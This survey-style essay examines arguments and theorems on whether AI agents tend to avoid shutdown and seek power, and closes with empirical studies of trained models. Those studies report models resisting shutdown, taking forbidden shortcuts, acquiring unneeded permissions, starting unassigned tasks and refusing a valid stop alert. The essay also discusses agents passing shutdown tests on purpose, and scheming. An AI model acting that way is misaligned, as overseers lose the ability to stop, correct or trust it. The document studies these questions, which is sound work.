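Thorstad bases an objection on splitting states. In his example, an agent can enter one of two rooms or a permanent shutdown state. He replaces the shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland, where the agent can move between any two states in one step but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. For most reward functions, in the sense of an orbit majority, entering Dreamland is then at least as likely to be optimal as entering either room. The states in Dreamland can be harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep.

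Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for Turner and colleagues. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers could remove the threat by teaching agents about Dreamland. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but he argues that by making it, they would give up the style of argument that led from the number of available options to shutdown avoidance.

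The conclusion is easier to accept than Thorstad suggests, because Dreamland would not make a dangerous agent safe. An agent rewarded only for paperclips gets zero reward in every Dreamland state, so adding more of these states changes the count but not the agent's behavior. But this also weakens the original argument, because a count that can change without affecting any particular agent is poor evidence of what that agent will do.

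A defender could also reply that an agent can count sheep outside Dreamland too. Suppose there are eight ways to do so in Dreamland and the same eight in each of two rooms outside it. Then there are 16 end states outside Dreamland and eight inside, so staying out is optimal with probability 2/3. The reply is reasonable if Dreamland contains only computations that the agent could run elsewhere, but it depends on describing the rooms in as much detail as Dreamland, which the theorems do not require.

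The reply that agents value similar states alike is plausible, but it may work only if they value those states very much alike. Suppose there are eight shutdown states and two rooms, and every reward follows the same bell curve. The shutdown states' rewards are correlated with each other, but each room's reward is independent of all the others.

| Correlation between shutdown states | Continuing is optimal |
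|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 0.9 | about 53% |
| 0.5 | about 35% |
| 0 | 20% |

Even a correlation of 0.9 removes most of the advantage of continuing. If the agent also values the two rooms exactly alike, the probability falls to 1/2 when the correlation between shutdown states is 1. The defender therefore has to explain why the shutdown states resemble one another more than the rooms do. We can still count groups of similar states, so Thorstad slightly overstates the case in saying that this reply abandons counting. But we need to know something about the agent's goals to decide which states belong together.

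Gallow's model has the same difficulty because it treats desires for different worlds as independent. In this model, if we learn that Sia loves a world with a million paperclips, we learn nothing about how she feels about a world with a million and one. With most goals that we can describe in a sentence, desires for such similar worlds are related.

### Rewards that depend on features

Turner has acknowledged a related limitation, which is that the theorems do not apply directly to the set of reward functions people might plausibly specify, because that set is not closed under permutation. Nobody can specify a separate reward for each of a trillion states, so people reward agents for observable features, such as eating dots in Pac-Man or scoring a touchdown in football. Shuffling those rewards among the states usually produces a reward function that no simple rule describes and that nobody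 would choose.

Turner's solution is to permute the weights of the features instead of the rewards of the states. If f₁, f₂, … are the features, the reward of a state s is

R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + …

and the orbit contains all the ways of rearranging the weights w₁, w₂, and so on.

In one of Turner's examples, an agent can finish in one of two states on its left or one of three on its right. The only shape on the left is a triangle, while the right has a circle and a star. If the reward depends only on the shape where the agent is standing, then for any three weights, going right is optimal for at least two thirds of the ways to assign them to the shapes. The original theorem, applied to the states themselves, guaranteed only a half.

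Defining reward over features can also weaken the result. Turner notes that raw reward functions might favour survival by 1,000 to 1, while reward functions that depend only on whether the agent is alive split evenly. In our example with two rooms, if the only features are "running" and "off", swapping their weights turns every reward function that favours "running" into one that favours "off", and vice versa.

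Sometimes no permutation of the weights is suitable. Suppose the features are an agent's two coordinates on a grid. Going left takes it through (−1, 0) to (−1, −1), and going right takes it through (1, 0) to (1, 1). The agent goes left if both weights are negative and right if both are positive, and swapping the weights changes neither choice. A half-turn about the starting point takes one path to the other, but it reverses the signs of both coordinates, which no rearrangement of weights can do. According to Turner, a symmetry between states carries over to features if relabelling the states and then reading off their features gives the same result as reading off the features and then relabelling them.

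Turner also considers an agent trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II, with a reward that is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If at least one weight is positive, a good training process should produce an agent that gathers that resource, which requires staying alive. If all the weights are negative, the agent learns to throw its resources away and has no incentive to avoid losing. We can work this out without counting permutations. To predict what the agent will do, we need to know which weights a designer is likely to choose, and designers have obvious reasons to make some of them positive.

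How much an agent's goals favour survival also depends on what those goals can assign value to. Turner compares goals that depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations, goals that depend only on its observations, and rewards for states. Suppose an agent that continues chooses between room A and room B ten times, and sees which room it is in each time. An agent that has shut down can still choose A or B ten times, but its choices have no effect. We draw the value of each possibility independently from the same continuous distribution.

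| What the goal depends on | Possibilities after shutting down | Possibilities after continuing | Continuing is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and observations | 1,024 | 1,024 | 50% |
| Final state | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Observations | 1 | 1,024 | 99.9% |

This matches Turner's ranking, in which instrumental convergence is nonexistent for goals about actions and observations, moderate for rewards on states and strong for goals about observations. We may want to reject the first row, because it seems odd for an agent to care which useless signals it sends after shutdown. But the 99.9% depends on agents that are nearly as odd, since they care about the exact order of their ten visits and the value they give one order is unrelated to the value they give any other.

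### What "most environments" could mean

Bostrom's thesis refers to a wide range of situations as well as a wide range of goals. The power-seeking theorems require certain symmetries of the environment, but they don't assign probabilities to environments. Turner and colleagues write that suitable forks in the road "seem reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions", but they don't prove this. Gallow knows of a natural way to spread probability over an agent's desires, but not over the decisions it might face. Some of his results hold for every decision, while others require assumptions about which decisions a superintelligent agent is likely to face.

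We can treat an orbit as a collection of environments, because shuffling rewards among fixed states has the same effect as fixing the rewards and shuffling which states lie behind which doors. The six reward functions in the two-room example then become six environments for the same agent. All six have one outcome behind the door marked "shut down" and two behind the door marked "continue", so the count doesn't measure how often real choices have this structure.

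The shape of the environment can also make the action that leads to more POWER suboptimal for most reward functions. In one environment, a detour leads to a state with POWER 3/4 instead of 2/3, but the detour is optimal for only a third of reward functions. Turner and colleagues explain that POWER depends on the mean of the best attainable values, while the probability that an action is optimal is more like a comparison of medians. The detour gives access to one extra outcome. For a third of reward functions, that outcome is the best one, and it is better than the next best by 1/4 on average. For the other two thirds, the longer route causes a loss, which is tiny when γ is close to 1. The average gain from the detour is therefore about 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, which is the difference between 3/4 and 2/3.

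A critic in an online discussion gave another example. Five states lie in a line, and the last is equivalent to shutdown. In each of the other four, the agent can stay or move on to the next state, but it can never go back. Suppose it maximises average reward, and the rewards are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. In the first state, moving on is optimal with probability 4/5, which is the probability that the best of the five states is further along. This probability is 3/4 in the second state and 2/3 in the third. Yet every step reduces the agent's POWER, which falls from 5/6 in the first state to 1/2 in the last as γ approaches 1. In the first three states, most reward functions therefore favour giving up POWER.

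Turner replied that most optimal policies still avoid the last state, since it is the best one with probability only 1/5. Both are right, because the critic was asking about individual steps and Turner about where the agent ends up. Turner also gave a criterion for when the two questions have the same answer. The sets of long-run outcomes available after the two actions must not overlap, and one must contain a copy of the other. On the one-way street they do overlap, because an agent that stays where it is can still move on later. Shutdown usually meets the first condition, since a dead agent can't do anything that a living one can. Turner agreed that the paper should have explained this more clearly.

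The critic also pointed out that the shutdown result does not cover a version of Pac-Man in which a ghost moves at random. No relabelling turns dying into one of the survivor's options, because dying leads to one end state for certain, while a player who survives can't be certain of reaching any particular end state.

They also disagreed about a robot in a room with a vase. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because that would reduce the robot's options. The critic objected that exchanging "broken" and "intact" turns every reward function that favours keeping the vase into one that favours breaking it, and that many reward functions don't depend on the vase at all. Turner answered that the claim concerns only whether the robot breaks the vase immediately. But if the robot maximises average reward and its reward function favours a broken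 vase, it gets the same average whether it breaks the vase now or later. The definition of "most" excludes such ties, so the majority for waiting consists only of reward functions that favour an intact vase. By the critic's argument, these make up at most half of an orbit.

### Averaging over all computable environments

Instead of choosing particular environments, we could include every environment that a computer program can simulate, and give simpler environments more weight. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter took this approach in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) to define machine intelligence. The intelligence of a policy π is its weighted average performance,

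Σ w(ν) V(π, ν)

where the sum runs over all environments ν in the class, V(π, ν) is the value π achieves in ν on a scale from 0 to 1, and w(ν) is the weight of ν. A standard choice of weight is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. The theoretical agent AIXI, which Hutter had introduced earlier, maximises this average by definition.

The length of a program depends on the reference machine that runs it. This matters little for prediction, because changing the machine changes the shortest program's length by at most a constant, which limits how many extra mistakes a predictor can make. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that agents have no such guarantee.

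The construction starts with any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and a small number ε. It then uses a machine that gives a large weight to one special environment. This environment behaves just like the usual mixture of environments while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. An agent that follows the policy therefore never finds evidence against the special environment. If it deviates, its expected value is below ε. AIXI with this machine therefore keeps doing nothing as long as it expects doing nothing to be worth more than ε.

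Whichever machine defines the scale of intelligence, a version of AIXI built with a different machine can score within ε of the lowest possible score. For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, some machine defines a scale on which that policy scores within ε of the maximum.

Dropping the weights and judging policies by Pareto optimality doesn't help, because Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If another policy does better in some environment, there is a second environment that behaves the same way until the two policies choose differently, and then rewards the original policy forever and punishes the other forever.

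Leike and Hutter also construct a machine that treats all actions symmetrically. It combines the agent's actions with a random string of bits before passing them to the environment, so the actions don't affect the probabilities of what the agent sees. If the agent cares only about a fixed number of steps, every policy is then optimal, and the agent has no reason to prefer actions that gain it power.

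All these machines give positive weight to every environment in the class, so the same sets of environments have weight zero under each machine. But the weights vary, so a set with most of the weight under one machine may not have most of it under another. Changing the machine can add very little to program length. For ε = 0.001, a program for the original machine needs at most ten extra bits to run on the machine that makes AIXI follow the chosen policy.

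Leike and Hutter regard these machines as unnatural, and their results do not show that ordinary programming languages give absurd rankings. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that no weights stay the same under repeated simulation. If we require a natural machine to be easy to simulate on some reference machine, we still have to choose the reference machine. Leike and Hutter therefore call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence. Adding more exploration can make an agent's long-run performance independent of the machine, but the agent has to try actions that it predicts are very likely to be harmful or dangerous.

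The choice of machine would also matter if goals were weighted by simplicity, which looks like a natural way to exclude the complicated reward functions that fill most orbits. A goal with a one-bit program has a weight of 1/2, as much as all other goals together can have. That goal could be "reward the agent only for being switched off" in one language and "reward the agent only for running" in another.

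## Whether real agents' goals follow any of these distributions

To turn a theorem about reward functions into a forecast about an agent, we need to know something about where the agent's goal came from. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the usual reasoning. We are drawing from a space with many more Xs than Ys, so unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Turner and colleagues provide such a count by proving that, in suitable environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. To conclude that an agent we build will probably resist being switched off, and that this is dangerous, we also need these premises:

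- The agent's situation has the symmetries that the theorem requires, under a description of outcomes that matches what the agent cares about.
- The agent has something like a reward function, and its choices depend on it.
- Training was not much more likely to produce a goal that favours shutdown than the permuted versions of that goal.
- An agent that prefers to keep running will act on this preference to a harmful degree.

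Most of the dispute is about the premise on training. If swapping the rewards of Off and a room never makes a goal more than k times less likely, the odds of shutting down are at most k to n for n rooms, which extends the earlier bound of k to 2 for two rooms. Extra rooms therefore strengthen the forecast only if k grows more slowly than n, and it doesn't for the designer who gives Off the top reward with probability 0.99.

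### Values that could not easily have been different

Thorstad calls permuted values motivationally inert, because an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. The rearranged versions matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. In that case, an agent that wants to shut down would have that goal only by luck, and if we trained many agents in slightly different ways, many would avoid shutdown.

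Thorstad uses himself as a counterexample. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. With different genes, parents and upbringing he might have had these values the other way round, and perhaps some people do, but he does not think this could easily have happened to him. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 raises the share of permutations that favour a crime from 1/2 to 3/4, but it does not make him more likely to commit one.

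The example shows that the count alone is not enough, but it is less convincing as a model of AI training, because we have long experience of how people acquire their values and none of training superintelligent agents. Thorstad argues that such an agent would need only a modest capacity for moral learning to conclude that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity. He reports that when he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to infect people with tumours to speed up the research.

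But an agent can know that something is wrong and do it anyway. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, had already distinguished moral understanding from moral motivation, and insisted that anyone who expects agents to lack the motivation must argue for it. Anyone who expects them to have it should have to argue for that too. He also objected that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers. We want to know what will happen given designers' choices, and a result that ignores those choices shows at most that designers should use some judgment.

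Even if most agents preferred to keep running, they might not do much harm. Thorstad distinguishes Goal Pursuit from the stronger claim of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that many agents will pursue certain means so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Most people want money without wanting to rule the world. Similarly, an agent that avoids shutdown only until it finishes sorting invoices could fit the shutdown theorem. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

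A defender could argue that an agent has a reason to permanently remove anyone's ability to switch it off, because that ability is a constant threat to its plans. Whether the agent would try depends on how much it wants to keep running and what else it values. We can't determine this from an orbit count, because it records which option is better under each reward function but not by how much.

### Ignorance and small probabilities

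One reply to Thorstad is that we don't know what goals training will produce, and a symmetric distribution, like Tarsney's, represents that ignorance. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject this kind of reasoning in a related debate about whether advanced AI systems will scheme, that is, pretend to share our aims while planning to gain power. According to the counting argument, scheming is likely because a schemer can have almost any goal, whereas a system that is not scheming must have a benign one.

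Belrose and Pope answer that a parallel argument would predict that neural networks fail on new data. The great majority of functions that fit a network's training examples give useless answers on other inputs. Trained networks still tend to generalise well, because training does not pick functions at random.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied to critics of his report that we should look for direct evidence about what training favours. He wrote that even if counting is enough to worry someone who has no such evidence, learning that training disfavours schemers could easily make scheming seem quite unlikely.

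On this view, a symmetric distribution is a starting point we should revise as we learn more. In the two-room example, it gives a probability of 2/3 that the agent's goal favours continuing. Suppose we test whether the agent shuts down when asked, and that agents whose goals favour shutting down always pass, while the others pass one time in ten. After a pass, the odds that the goal favours continuing fall from 2:1 to 1:5, a probability of 1/6. But if agents whose goals favour continuing recognise the test and pass it on purpose, a pass is no evidence either way, and the probability stays at 2/3. How much we can learn from such tests therefore depends on whether agents behave in them as they would elsewhere.

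Another reply is that if an agent could do enormous harm, a probability well below one half is enough for concern. Small risks also add up. If each of 100 systems independently had a 1% chance of resisting shutdown, the chance that at least one would resist would be about 63%. This is a good reason to take small probabilities seriously, but an orbit majority doesn't guarantee even a 1% chance of resistance, as the designer's case showed.

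### The distribution that training produces

In an online discussion of Gallow's paper, a commenter called the idea of "most goals" highly arbitrary at best and incoherent at worst. The commenter argued that the only non-arbitrary measure over goals is the one induced by our actual training procedure. In principle, we could run the procedure many times and record how often each goal results. The commenter thought it far from obvious that this distribution would be dangerous in the way assumed in arguments for instrumental convergence.

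This is the right kind of distribution for a forecast, but it is defined only for a fixed training procedure, including the data and the network's design. Developers use different procedures and keep changing them. To forecast what future systems will do, we would have to say how likely each procedure is, and that choice could be arbitrary too. We would also need a way to tell what goal a trained system has.

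Gallow has answered a similar complaint from another critic. He said he chose the most natural distribution he could think of and was trying to be charitable to the instrumental convergence thesis. He asked which distribution we should use instead to understand the claim that a superintelligent agent's desires are likely to favour seeking power. The question is fair, because a claim about what is likely needs some distribution. Defenders have tried giving simpler goals more weight and excluding goals that don't fit the agent's behaviour in training.

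### Weighting goals by simplicity

Most members of a typical orbit are complicated. If training favours simple goals, we might halve a goal's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description.

Suppose an agent can end up in Off or in any of 1,024 rooms, and consider only goals that reward a single end state. In one simple language, the goal "Off" is described by 0, and each room by 1 followed by ten bits for the room's number. Off then has weight 1/2. Each room has an 11-bit description and weight 1/2,048, so the rooms together also have weight 1/2, although they outnumber Off 1,024 to 1. With about a million rooms, each room number takes 20 bits, and the rooms' total weight is still 1/2.

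The same cancellation happens in general. Suppose a goal with a K-bit description favours shutting down, and N permutations turn it into N different goals that favour continuing. We can describe each new goal by giving the original description, a number of log₂ N bits to pick out the permutation, and c bits of instructions for finding and applying it. Its weight is therefore at least

2^(−K − log₂ N − c) = 2^(−K) × 2^(−c) / N

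Adding up the weights of the N new goals cancels the N, so together they have at least 2^(−c) times the weight of the original goal. The same bound holds when we add up the weights of all the goals that favour shutting down, provided no two of them lead to the same new goal.

This no longer guarantees a majority. If c is 5 and there are no ties, the bound implies that the agent continues with probability at least 1/33, or about 3%. If c is 100, the guaranteed probability is less than one in 10³⁰. The true probability could be much higher, because many goals that favour continuing have short descriptions of their own.

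Simplicity weighting also limits how much more probable continuing can be than shutting down. If we generate goals by tossing a coin for each bit of a computer program, each goal gets roughly its simplicity weight. A short program can take any goal that ranks a room highest and swap that room's reward with Off's. The program doesn't have to include the room's number, because it can search for the highest reward. If this program takes d bits, continuing is at most 2^d times as probable as shutting down, however many rooms there are. With d = 20, that limit is about a million, even with a trillion rooms.

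In another online discussion, one participant asked whether the power-seeking results would survive if simpler goals got more weight. A second thought they would, because for every goal that does not favour seeking power there are N that do, each only slightly more complex. A critic pointed out that specifying one of the N goals takes about log₂ N bits, which cancels their advantage in number. The second participant accepted this but still thought power-seeking would be at worst a little less probable than the alternative. The critic replied that the instructions for specifying such a goal must include a representation of the whole environment and a way to check each permutation, which would take far more than 100 bits. The second participant then withdrew the original claim.

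Turner had already proved a bound like the one above, and considers it very loose because it includes only goals made by permuting other goals. In the discussion, Turner added that simple goals such as "take this action at this step" exist for every action, so accounting for simplicity would change the numbers but not the overall conclusion. But that reply was about goals that depend on the agent's own actions, for which Turner finds no instrumental convergence.

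A reader of Turner's proof suggested comparing power-seeking goals with goals that people would endorse. Suppose the simplest goal is 20 bits shorter than the simplest goal people would endorse, and permuting a goal adds 15 bits to its length. Some power-seeking goal is then at least 5 bits shorter than any goal people would endorse, and so has at least 32 times the weight of any such goal. Turner found the conclusion plausible but noted that the simplest goal probably values everything equally, which gives an agent no reason to seek power. The comparison also leaves out the training data, which may rule out many of the shortest goals.

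### Goals that fit the training data

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only training-compatible reward functions, which are those that make the trained agent's action optimal in every state the agent visited during training.

One example is the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were therefore both compatible with the training rewards. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

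Krakovna and Kramar consider an agent that can either shut down or continue in a situation it never met in training. They make these assumptions:

- The agent has learned a goal that we can treat as a reward function, and this goal is a uniformly random choice from the training-compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions, and no reward is negative.
- The agent can't get from the new situation to any state that it visited in training.
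- The agent cares enough about the future. More precisely, for at least one state that it can reach and keep returning to, the discounted number of visits is greater than 1.

Let n be the number of states that meet the last condition. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals. The reason is that training places no constraint on the rewards of states the agent never visited. We can therefore swap the reward for shutting down with the reward of any of the n states and still have a training-compatible goal. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem then gives an n-fold majority. (If optimal actions take future rewards into account, the agent must also have been unable to reach the unvisited states during training. Otherwise, a large reward in one of them could have made a different action optimal.)

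In this model, the agent receives the reward for shutting down only once, whereas in our earlier examples it received the reward for Off at every step. With two rooms and γ = 0.9, shutting down is worth 0.9 times its reward, and going to a room is worth 8.1 times the room's reward. With the rewards 3, 2 and 1, continuing is best under all six ways of assigning them. With 10, 1 and 0, continuing is best under four of the six, and shutting down is best under the two that assign it the 10.

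Krakovna and Kramar's conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that agents learn goals with no negative rewards. If we subtract 4 from each of the rewards 3, 2 and 1, they become −1, −2 and −3, and all six assignments favour shutting down, because a single penalty is better than an endless series of them. If Off gives its reward at every step, subtracting 4 from all the rewards doesn't change which option each assignment favours.

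A uniform distribution over training-compatible reward functions exists only if we limit the size of the rewards. Multiplying a compatible reward function by a positive number leaves it compatible, so without a limit the set has infinite volume. If all rewards must lie between 0 and 1, a uniform distribution exists and treats the unvisited states alike, so the argument still relies on symmetry, but only for states outside training. This is more plausible than symmetry over all goals, because designers can check an agent's behaviour in training but have less control over how it generalises.

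But the assumption also means that we can infer almost nothing from training about what the agent values in new situations, which conflicts with Belrose and Pope's observation about how networks generalise. Turner made a similar objection, using a network trained to guide a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse tended to go to the top right and sometimes to the cheese. Very few training-compatible reward functions lead to this behaviour, because most of them reward arbitrary squares in the new mazes. Turner had predicted the behaviour by assuming that training strengthens tendencies related to whatever usually accompanied reward.

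Krakovna replied that the paper is meant to predict only that an agent is likely to seek power, not which goal it will learn. She expected the tendencies Turner described to lead to some power-seeking too. That may be right, but the theorem doesn't prove it, since it covers only the uniform distribution.

### Reward functions and goals

Turner also came to doubt whether we should describe a trained agent's goals by a reward function. *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward is a tool for shaping an agent and not a measure of what the agent wants. In a typical training method, the agent acts, and the algorithm computes a reward and adjusts the network to make actions that got more reward than expected more likely. If we reward a robot for picking up trash, we strengthen the parts of its network that made it recognise trash and move towards it. The robot may then tend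 to pick up trash without valuing reward or ranking every state of the world by how much reward it gives.

In 2023 Turner added a warning to an earlier article about the power-seeking theorems. Turner still considered the article's narrow technical claims correct but called the article practically irrelevant to alignment, because reward functions are not goals and real agents do not follow optimal policies. Turner wrote that the later work with Tadepalli treats reward functions more realistically because it does not assume that the agent adopts them as goals.

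In the discussion of Krakovna and Kramar's paper, another participant defended the use of reward functions, arguing that an agent can behave as if it maximises one without representing it internally, just as an object conserves momentum whatever we call it. Turner agreed that we can nearly always find a reward function afterwards that fits an agent's behaviour. But predicting what the agent will do in a new situation requires knowing the function in advance, and Turner thinks training-compatible sets are a poor guide to it. Turner still expects instrumental convergence in agents that pursue goals, but doesn't accept these results as a valid argument for it.

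### Measurements on trained models

We can also test how often trained models resist shutdown or acquire resources. These tests show what kinds of behaviour training produces, but they can't directly reveal a model's goals.

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave models simple maths problems and warned them of a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions, which some models often did. But according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave three leading models clearer instructions, the resistance disappeared. The original test may therefore have measured how models interpret ambiguous instructions.

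Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to avoid this problem. They gave ten models seven computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as keeping a machine running or taking extra resources. Each model did eight versions of every task three times, making 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models took it in 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

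The versions of each task show when models take shortcuts.

| Rules on the shortcut | Official procedure | Shortcut helps with the task | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Works | Yes | 4 of 210 |
| Forbidden | Blocked | Yes | 37 of 210 |
| Permitted | Works | Yes | 17 of 210 |
| Permitted | Works | No | 1 of 210 |

Models took the shortcut more often when it was useful, and most often when they could not finish the task without it, as we would expect if they chose it as a means to an end. But even when the official procedure was blocked, they took it in fewer than one run in five. Telling them that the task was critical made no difference. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, a reminder of the rules reduced shortcuts from 13 of 18 runs to 4 of 18, so the behaviour also depends heavily on the instructions. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that these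 results do not by themselves confirm the instrumental convergence thesis, because the experiments measured the models' behaviour and not their goals.

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, had seven models administer a Linux computer, with 400 tasks each. A language model looked for signs of power-seeking, such as acquiring unnecessary permissions, and flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks. Human reviewers agreed in 40 cases. The corrected rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often started tasks nobody had yet assigned it. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of this to hallucination. Threatening to terminate models that did badly did not increase power-seeking. The uncorrected rate was 1% with the threat alone and 2% without it.

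Refusals to stop were much more common than power-seeking. In some runs, the researchers sent a security alert with a valid code that told the model to abandon its task. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 60 to 70%, although their power-seeking rates were only 1.5% and 1.0%. Azarm and colleagues score these refusals separately, as resistance to changes of goal. Claude treated the alert as an attempt to manipulate it, because it arrived as a user message and not a system message. A model that refuses for this reason may be trying to obey the people it believes are in charge, but its refusal is still a problem for the people who want to stop it.

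Both benchmarks tested finished models. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) instead followed one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through the later stages of its training. At 16 points, the model answered the same 76 prompts on topics such as shutdown, copying itself and deception, and another language model judged whether the answers contained power-seeking reasoning.

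| Stage of training | Answers with power-seeking reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems. The rate rose and then fell to about a quarter of its peak, although the prompts stayed the same. A count of possible reward functions would be the same at every stage, so it could not have predicted this change.

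The exact percentages are uncertain because a second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak. The test also measures what the model writes, not what it does with real tools. In preliminary results for a larger, 32-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 35.5% before reinforcement learning to 22.4% at the end.
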